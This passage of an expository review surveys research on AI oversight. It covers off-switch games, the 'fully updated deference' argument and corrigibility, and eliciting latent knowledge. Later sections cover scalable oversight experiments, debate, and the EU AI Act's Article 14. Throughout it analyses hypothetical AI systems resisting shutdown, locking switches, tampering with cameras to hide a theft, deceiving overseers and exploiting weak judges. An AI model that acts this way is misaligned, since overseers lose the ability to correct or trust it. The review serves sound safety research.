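In this game the owner contributes only information. A robot that could perfectly predict her answer would get the full 8 without asking her. If its predictions were wrong 1% of the time, it would get 7.88, so asking a perfectly rational owner would add only 0.12. If interrupting her lowered the payoff by more than that, both of them would be better off if the robot didn't ask. This supports Christiano's claim that replacing a human with accurate predictions changes little, but it also means the robot gives her authority no weight beyond the information she provides.

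The information can be about the world rather than her preferences. A robot that knows exactly what she values may still not know, as she does, that the tax office has just asked for the papers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

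Suppose the owner errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 6.8. The robot could instead lock the switch and spend a week reading her email, after which it would misjudge which papers are rubbish 5% of the time. Acting on its own judgment would then be worth 7.4. It could also read the email, leave the switch alone and ask her afterwards, but asking would lower the average value because she would then make more mistakes than the robot.

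Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the problem of fully updated deference as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to the research program of Russell's center at Berkeley. The LessWrong page *updated deference* sets out the argument. An AI that is unsure of its goal and thinks people know the goal better might let them shut it down so they can pursue the goal themselves. But it will usually do better by staying on, learning the goal from them, and then pursuing it more effectively than they could. If it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down even before it has learned anything.

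Two obvious fixes fail. Designers could make the AI believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people, but then it would have no reason to think that their decision to shut it down reflects the goal either. Or the AI could believe that what people do is fairly good under every goal it still considers possible, so that watching them doesn't reveal which goal is right. But a more capable AI could probably find actions that are even better under all of those goals. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help, because the AI will average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if it had a single fixed goal.

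Whether this is a problem depends on what the AI ends up believing. If its starting assumptions lead it to the right goal, people have little to fear from its disobedience, and *updated deference* concedes that alignment would then reduce to building that AI. Disobedience is dangerous when the assumptions are wrong. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical system designed to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

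The argument is strongest for an AI that can collect almost all the evidence there is. A less capable office robot keeps finding new papers, and it has a reason to ask its owner about them as long as the owner knows things it can't learn more easily another way. Uncertainty may therefore keep a limited robot deferring to its owner for as long as it is in use, but it is a poor safeguard as robots get better at learning.

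### An error in the robot's goal

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, challenges an assumption behind the proof that waiting never hurts, which is that the robot's probabilities for U are sound. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models, including the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a human's goals by interacting with her.) A bug in the robot's code can make these probabilities wrong in a way that no amount of uncertainty fixes.

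Suppose a programmer enters the value of shredding papers the owner needs as +20 instead of −20. The robot is still unsure whether the owner needs the papers, but it now expects shredding them to do good either way, with an average value of 12. If she tries to switch it off, it can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which it is. One robot in ten has a sign error and scores the −50 outcome as +54. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and the risky path is the bad one, so it takes that path whatever the human says and loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, and the human would be better off without the robot.

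An off switch that the robot is free to ignore makes no difference, since the faulty robot will ignore it. The outcome improves if the designers make every robot obey a shutdown order regardless of its own calculations. The human can then tell every robot to take the safe path and shut down any that disobeys. She gets 1 from each of the nine working robots and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works, it will take that route, and the average will be negative again.

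One reply is that designers can test the robot's model first. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the robot follows orders for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted them. If not, the robot obeys the human from then on. This test catches many errors, but it would miss a robot whose software treats "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action. That robot's model would predict every order correctly during the trial, so the robot would pass the test and then never shut down.

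*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Milli and colleagues consider a robot's readiness to ignore bad orders a feature, while Carey considers it a bug. The shredding example supports both views. An owner who is wrong half the time is better off if the robot ignores her, as long as the robot's model is right. If the model has a sign error, ignoring her is the worst thing the robot could do. The robot can't tell which situation it is in, because it would have to use the same model to check.

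Carey argues that the off switch should depend on a small module that engineers can verify rigorously, so that the switch works even if the rest of the system has serious bugs. The system should have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Despite his criticisms, he thinks it quite feasible to describe such systems within the CIRL framework.

### When the robot can see something the human can't

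Even an error-free robot working for a perfectly rational human may sometimes do best to bypass her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In its main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs for running the code are as follows.

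| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She should refuse with version 1.0, because +3 and −5 average to −1, and agree with version 2.0, because +5 and −1 average to 2. She has version 2.0 half the time, and they get nothing when she refuses, so their overall average is 1.

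They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 3 or −1, depending on the user's version. When the assistant asks about modern code, the user refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0, so she avoids the crash. The average over the four combinations is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other plan does as well. She can also infer from being asked that the code is modern.

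Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make every decision without any loss. In the original off-switch game, that party is the human. When each party knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant ask permission less often. In one variant they describe, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant has one of two types of code to run. If she sees only the first digit of her version, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best plan raises the average to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. It asks only about the other type, which is disastrous with one version, and she now knows enough to block that combination. If it asked about both types, she couldn't tell which one she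 was approving, so blocking the disaster would also block a useful run.

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her what it sees. If it can pass on everything it has observed, she can again make every decision without loss. If it can choose from only a few messages, the remedy is less reassuring, because slightly enlarging that set can sometimes make the assistant ask her less often.

All of these results assume that the assistant and the user have identical interests, that asking her carries no penalty, and that they make only one decision. So when the assistant bypasses her in this model, it is acting for her benefit. But an outside observer would see the same behavior from Carey's faulty robot. Requiring the assistant always to ask would make the two easier to tell apart, but it would lower the payoff by 0.75 per decision in the file-deletion game.

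### Accepting correction whatever the robot believes

The robot in the off-switch game lets the human stop it because she is probably right. Soares and colleagues wanted a system, which they called corrigible, that would accept correction even when it calculated that she was wrong. It must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and it must ensure that any new systems it builds are correctable too.

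Obedience of this kind can lead to worse outcomes. If the owner of the office robot is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12 × 0.5 = 2, while acting is worth 4. A corrigible robot waits anyway and, if its model is right, loses 2 on average. But suppose its model may have missed a disaster, in which shredding the papers would be worth −100 to the owner. By stopping the robot half the time, she would avoid a loss of 50 on average. Her veto is then worth having if the chance of such a mistake is more than about 4%. Designers may well think the chance is that high, even when the robot has no doubt about its model.

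Researchers have found it hard to specify a goal that would make a system let people decide whether to switch it off. Soares and colleagues considered a system that does its normal job until someone presses a shutdown button, and then earns a fixed reward for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the system has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the system has an incentive to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

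They then examined a method called utility indifference, which sets the reward for shutting down equal to whatever the system would have expected to receive if nobody had pressed the button. The system no longer gains anything by making a press more or less likely, but two problems remain. One is that a system writing software to control construction machinery won't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the shutdown button, because it expects the same reward after a press whether or not the machinery stops.

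The other problem is that the system can gain by making bad outcomes trigger the button. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin comes up heads and nothing if it comes up tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin comes up tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the system earns 10, so its compensation for being shut down would also be 10. It now expects 10 either way. A more powerful system might arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes and take wild gambles in the meantime.

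"Corrigibility" also argues against adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, since a system that wants to resist will look for methods the penalties don't cover. It compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. The paper, published in 2015, reports no known solution that meets all its requirements.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalizes the earlier results on resistance to shutdown. It considers an agent that simply maximizes expected reward and has two special actions. One switches the agent off, after which its reward is always zero. The other rewires its reward to a constant more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise earn in a step. Such an agent would prefer to rewire its reward. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes Nayebi's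 alternative as a set of goals in strict order of priority, which provably meets criteria for corrigibility without requiring the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati also built their own model of when a system should consult a person who can't watch everything. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action. A control layer around the agent chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and she oversees in the same step. Otherwise, the agent's action goes ahead.

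She therefore can't override a system that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati left this power out to study what would lead a system to defer voluntarily where forced intervention is impractical. Their main theorem is that if a control layer switches from asking to playing in some situation and is no worse off, the human is no worse off either.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a potential game, which means that whenever one player alone changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a single shared score. The human's payoff is then the shared score plus a part that depends only on what the control layer does. The second, called the ask-burden assumption, is that this extra part doesn't fall when the layer switches from asking to playing. So if the switch leaves the layer no worse off, the shared score doesn't fall. The extra part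 doesn't fall either, so the human is no worse off.

The second assumption is more restrictive than it looks, because it excludes a human who benefits from questions in ways the shared score leaves out, such as staying in practice.

The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use one with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem then becomes trivial, because players with identical payoffs can't gain at each other's expense. Most of the difficulty falls to the designers, who have to state which actions are unsafe in every situation. If each player's reward can also differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the human may lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ) when the layer stops asking, where γ is the weight the players give to each step relative to the one before. With a γ of 0.99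 and a κ of 0.1, the loss could be as high as 40.

The first test of the model used a 10-by-12 grid. After an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, the researchers placed lava across that route in three places. The penalty was 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If the human always oversaw when asked, and this always prevented the accident, asking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of stepping into lava was above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. After training, the agent still reached the goal and never touched the lava, and the two players intervened at 28% of steps.

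Overman and Bayati prove that among all the ways to avoid every unsafe action, the one with the least oversight is stable, since neither player can safely cut back alone. But the rules of the game also allow a much worse stable outcome, in which the layer never asks, the human never oversees, and the agent walks into the lava. Neither player can improve matters alone, because asking is wasted effort if the human never oversees, and overseeing is wasted effort if the layer never asks. Their guarantee that learning will settle on a stable outcome doesn't by itself exclude this one. In their experiments, both players began by intervening about half the time, which gave them many chances to learn that asking and overseeing work when combined.

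The second test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Overman and Bayati used two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the control layer and one as the human, and trained each separately. After training, the layer asked at 99.4% of risky decisions and 3.9% of safe steps, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky decisions and 2.7% of safe steps.

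These figures show that two models can learn to coordinate without communicating. They don't show that oversight would catch the assistant's mistakes, because the scenarios guaranteed a safe result whenever the layer asked about a risky decision and the simulated human oversaw it. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

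## An overseer who cannot see what the system knows

The assistant in the file-deletion game had the same interests as its user, so it had good reason to tell her what it could see. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how people could get such information from a system that has only learned to produce results that look good to them. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, which looks for alignment methods that would still work on very capable AI.

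### A diamond and a camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors, locks and motors that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but she doesn't know how to operate all the equipment, so an AI does it for her.

The AI's predictor takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. A second model, trained on people's judgments of such videos, estimates how good the forecast would look to them. A search procedure repeats this for many sequences and picks one that scores well.

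A plan may be as simple as shutting a door in front of a robber, or it may consist of thousands of motor commands that nobody can follow. The owner can still judge a complicated plan by its forecast video, but a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or makes the camera replay old footage, can score as well as one that stops the robber. Suppose the search finds four plans with perfect scores, and only one of them keeps the diamond in the vault. If the AI picks among them at random, the owner has a three in four chance of losing the diamond, even though all four videos look good.

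The overseer can reject any plan, so she has full causal power, one of the four conditions for effective oversight. But she has no epistemic access, because her only information is the video. An off switch wouldn't help either, since she would see no reason to press it.

Christiano and colleagues think she should install more cameras, but they don't want to rely on this. A sophisticated enough plan might fool all the cameras at once. They also think it is dangerous for people to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Sending someone to inspect the vault could fail too, since in the extreme case the AI could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

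They would rather use what the predictor has already worked out. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has left with the real one, its calculations must somehow represent the fake or the tampering. If the owner could ask whether the diamond would still be on the pedestal and get an honest "no", she could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

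### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to let her question the predictor is to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. Its designers can't train it on the hardest cases, because nobody knows the right answers. But they can have a weak AI operate the vault so clumsily that people can always tell what happened. They can then train the reporter on those people's answers and hope that its own answers stay honest when a stronger AI operates the vault.

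Christiano and colleagues describe two very different things this training could produce. One is a direct translator, which puts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault. The other is a human simulator, which takes the video and the list of actions and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

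The table gives each reporter's answer to the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | What people can see | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber hides the theft with an obvious photograph over the lens | A photograph of a diamond | No | No |
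| The robber leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

The training examples include only cases like the first three, so the two reporters get the same score. They give different answers only in the last case, the one the owner needs help with.

Mistakes in the examples would make matters worse. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 20 of them wrong. The human simulator repeats their mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,980, so training would favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because they think getting the translator is hard enough even with perfect labels.

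They also considered ways to get correct labels for harder cases. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then writes down what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer will give a wrong answer here, and the direct translator will do better.

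But training could also produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match every label the operator wrote and would fail only when the AI exploited a weakness that no person would have thought of, which a very capable AI might do.

Christiano and colleagues test every proposal by having a "builder" suggest a training method and a "breaker" look for a plausible situation in which the method would lead to a plainly wrong answer that the system had the information to correct. One such situation is enough to reject the method. They chose this strict standard because they fear that a method that works on AI of human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. The standard doesn't establish how likely a failure is, and they say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters ordinary training would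 find.

The human simulator serves much the same purpose as the predictor in Christiano's warehouse. He argued that if such a predictor is accurate, any remaining failure would also have happened under human oversight. The vault is an example. The owner would lose the diamond whether she watched every video herself or her AI predicted her reaction, so involving her in every decision again wouldn't make the system any better aligned.

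### Checking facts with a machine's help

Researchers can't measure how often people misjudge a vault if no one ever finds out what happened inside, so they study questions that are hard for most people but that more careful checking can settle. Their goal, called amplified or scalable oversight, is to use AI to help people judge AI outputs that they couldn't judge well alone. In an encouraging early result, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

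Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers to users was accurate. They compared every rating with a label from high-quality human raters.

They also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with this answer.

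The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters, recruited online and not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

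Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters from the same pool as before into ten groups. One group worked without help. Eight saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, the quotations it had chosen, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The tenth saw two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

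Showing raters the search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% for raters without help.

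Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the sentences the AI got right. But on the sentences it got wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, so on average the help made no clear difference. The verdict by itself also seemed to lower accuracy when it was wrong, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

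The researchers repeated the most successful condition with more raters so they could take majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%.

Some of that last gain probably came from practice, since the repeat was open to everyone who had taken part before and people were getting better at the task. In a later round, raters without any help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts raised accuracy to 90.3%. By then the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing these more experienced raters the AI's full report, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone.

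The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the results, which they list as a key limitation. Another problem would remain even with a better threshold. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. No person saw the other 125 or so, because the AI was more confident about them. The method depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong, and the vault's owner cannot count on that.

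### What happened on other tasks

Later studies have found it hard to repeat this success. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions from nine sources, including difficult science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone may be lying. Excluding one source that the AI had nearly mastered, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and combining its answers with people's raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it could have added almost nine percentage points. But the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was little help in choosing which questions to send to people.

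Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting the AI's correct answers, and they did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. Another method divided each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts the AI was unsure of. It helped with some kinds of question but not with spotting deception. The researchers suspect this is because it broke down the topic of the conversation instead of the question raters had to answer, which was whether the AI was deceiving someone.

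*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to a real overseer's work. The 3,957 questions included whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. A committee of three people was right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

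None of the methods they tested came close to this. When people saw three possible answers from the AI, the committees' accuracy on the questions it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A method that divided the questions into parts had a similar effect. The drop barely showed in the overall averages, because people also did better on the questions the AI got right. Committees recognized 89.7% of the unsafe detailed plans without help and 81.2% after seeing the AI's three answers.

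Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change. But the pattern is the same as in the fact-checking study, and it is bad for oversight. An owner who agrees with her AI more often will look more accurate as long as the AI is usually right, but she loses the occasional corrections that she can add as an overseer.

### Whether a prediction of the raters would do

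In December 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues announced the fact-checking work in a post on the Alignment Forum. They argued that people will probably have to stay involved in overseeing AI even if it becomes the better rater. One of their reasons was that human values keep changing, so an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them.

One commenter doubted that asking people is a direct way to learn their values, because their answers depend on context and they sometimes reject those answers when they think about how they reached them. The commenter also argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system that a sufficiently capable AI could predict. Before an important decision, the AI could predict the committee's verdict and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction was accurate, the committee wouldn't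 have to meet. The commenter added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only in the AI's reasoning.

In reply, Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. They thought people would have to check, but could check less if the predictions held up. Some checking would have to continue, because values change and an AI that understood its situation might behave differently once in use. They also said they were mainly concerned with training, evaluation and monitoring, and much less with approving decisions as they happen.

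The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The commenter is essentially proposing a human in the counterfactual loop, and Christiano's random consultations already provide the checks that Bridgers and colleagues call for, by showing whether the AI's predictions match people's real answers. They are right that such checks are needed, because an AI can't verify its own predictions. But their argument supports consulting people about a sample of decisions, not about every one.

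Neither side mentioned that this kind of check would pass in the vault example. If the committee saw the same video as the predictor, it would approve the fake diamond, as predicted. The comparison tests how well the AI predicts people, and a human simulator is very good at that. To find a problem that the prediction missed, real people must be able to collect their own evidence, for instance by opening the vault and testing the diamond.

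### Letting two systems argue

Designers can have one AI expose another's mistakes, instead of helping the judge directly. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions on technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Suppose a judge who has never heard of Concorde has to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

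The first debater might say that the plane was an Air France Concorde that crashed after leaving Paris for New York with 100 passengers. The second replies that it was a prototype, that everyone on board worked on the project, and that the crash proved such aircraft would never be practical. The first points out that airlines had been selling seats on Concorde since 1976. The second must deny this too, or explain why people would buy tickets to fly on a prototype for 24 years. The disagreement is now about whether airlines sold tickets, which the judge could settle with an old timetable even though she knows almost nothing about aircraft.

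Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. The debater with the false answer has to keep inventing claims to support the old ones, while the honest debater only has to find one false claim that the judge can check. Like the arguments among Hugh's staff, debate fails when a lie can be told quickly but takes a long time to refute.

In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could question it, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

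The gain is less impressive than it looks, because judges started at 41.3% on questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would average 50%. Groups did better than individuals, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when researchers weighted and combined several judges' votes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser did not help overall.

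Debate did worse in the fact-checking experiment. Raters who saw two opposing reports didn't rely on the AI too much, but they were no more accurate than raters without help, even when one report contained the evidence they needed. Jain and colleagues suggest that the two reports may have been too long, since they were twice the length of any other form of help. Their AI also had no training in arguing for both sides. Or the raters may have ignored the reports.

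### When the judge is much weaker

If AI keeps improving and people don't, the gap between debaters and judges will grow. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what this does to oversight. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. Depending on the game, the overseer judges a debate or looks for a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, deliberate flaws in computer code, or signs that a fictional AI is trying to escape.

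They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent should win half its games. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the overseer should win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues gave each model a rating for each role in each game, and compared these with its general ability rating on a public website where people compare chatbots' answers.

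On the main set of debate questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In the code game, greater ability helped attackers more than overseers, though mainly because more capable models were more likely to write a flaw that worked at all.

Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a still stronger one. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. They calculated the best number of steps for each game. When the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

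Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so Debate's large lead over them is partly because guessing works better in Debate. The numbers come from lines fitted to the results of simple games, in which the researchers told the models to be deceptive, and the ratings reflect what people like in a chatbot as well as how capable it is.

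A knowledge gap between critic and judge can help debate, because a critic can inform the judge only if it knows something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model criticize its answer, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a procedure in which the judge heard only from the model that solved the problem.

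Debate made the judge more accurate in three of the five pairs of models tested and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to report the criticism without checking it. The gap was widest in one of the successful pairs, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, the debater, could solve 62.5% of the logic problems by itself and Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, only 12.5%.

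This fits the results from the four games. A stronger critic can find more of the errors, but the judge has to be able to confirm them. In programming and logic, checking an error is often much easier than finding it. A counterexample to a program, for instance, is a single input that makes it fail. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and that they don't know whether it holds where no program can check the answer. They also found that one round of criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so longer arguments used more resources without making the judge more accurate.

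AI judges also vary in ways that have little to do with the size of the gap. Carro and colleagues found that, when judges were not assigned an initial belief, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. They conclude that debate is promising for human judges, but that designers shouldn't assume an AI can replace them.

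Very weak judges may do better when the experts cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a procedure in which the experts reduce a complicated disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. The procedure raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. It makes the judge's task easier but relies on the experts to pick the right points.

Debate can also be used to train a system, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a version in which one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies and an AI judge decides. As its title indicates, this reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing what its designers wanted. But Carro and colleagues also cite a study in which debaters trained on a weaker judge's verdicts became better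 both at mathematics and at exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that debate would save the diamond, even if all its other problems were solved. Debate would help the owner with any trick that a debater could explain to her, much as the human operator's labels did. But a reporter could still learn to simulate what she would believe after hearing the best arguments on both sides. Such a reporter would be wrong less often than one that simulated her unaided, but it would still be wrong about any trick that no argument could make clear to her. Researchers can't easily measure how many such tricks there are, because they need to know the right answer themselves to score the judge.

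## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to ensure that somebody can catch an AI system's mistakes. Many of these mistakes are simple. For example, a bank's software might refuse someone a loan because of a debt she has already repaid, and a person who opened the file could see the error. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit, according to the Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*.

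The Act gives some duties to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and others to the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Suppose a software company provides a system that scores each loan applicant from 0 to 100, and a bank deploys it. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 50, and a loan officer oversees the system.

### What the provider must make possible

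The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" as setting a minimum that the oversight measures must reach, so a dashboard that displays every relevant figure would still fall short if nobody could read it in time to act.

Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. For the loan system, the main risk is probably discrimination. Article 14 does not cover bad loans that only cost the bank money. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, such as branches using a car-loan score for mortgages.

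The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a button that holds back refusal letters, and tell the bank to limit how many files the officer handles in a day. This flexibility is sensible, since a software company can't run a bank's loan department, but it also lets a provider leave much of the work to a customer who may do it badly.

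Article 14 then lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor the system.** The loan officer should know its limits, such as poor accuracy for people with short credit histories, and be able to spot unexpected behaviour.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** She should keep this tendency in mind when she reads a score.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** She should know whether the difference between a 48 and a 52 means anything.
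- **Reject the output.** In any particular case, she should be able to disregard, override or reverse the score, or decide not to use the system at all.
- **Stop the system.** A stop button or something similar should bring it to a halt in a safe state. For the bank, this might mean that new applications wait for a person instead of being refused.

These abilities amount to what Baum and Laux call a switch. Christiano's warehouse would not provide them, no matter how accurate its predictions were, because it has no override or stop button.

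Article 14 requires the provider to enable the officer to do these things, but it doesn't require her to do any of them. This matters most for automation bias, because she can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. An on-screen warning about the bias might satisfy the Article's wording without changing her decisions.

### Two people for an identification

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act treats this requirement for prior approval as human oversight, though Baum and Laux wouldn't.

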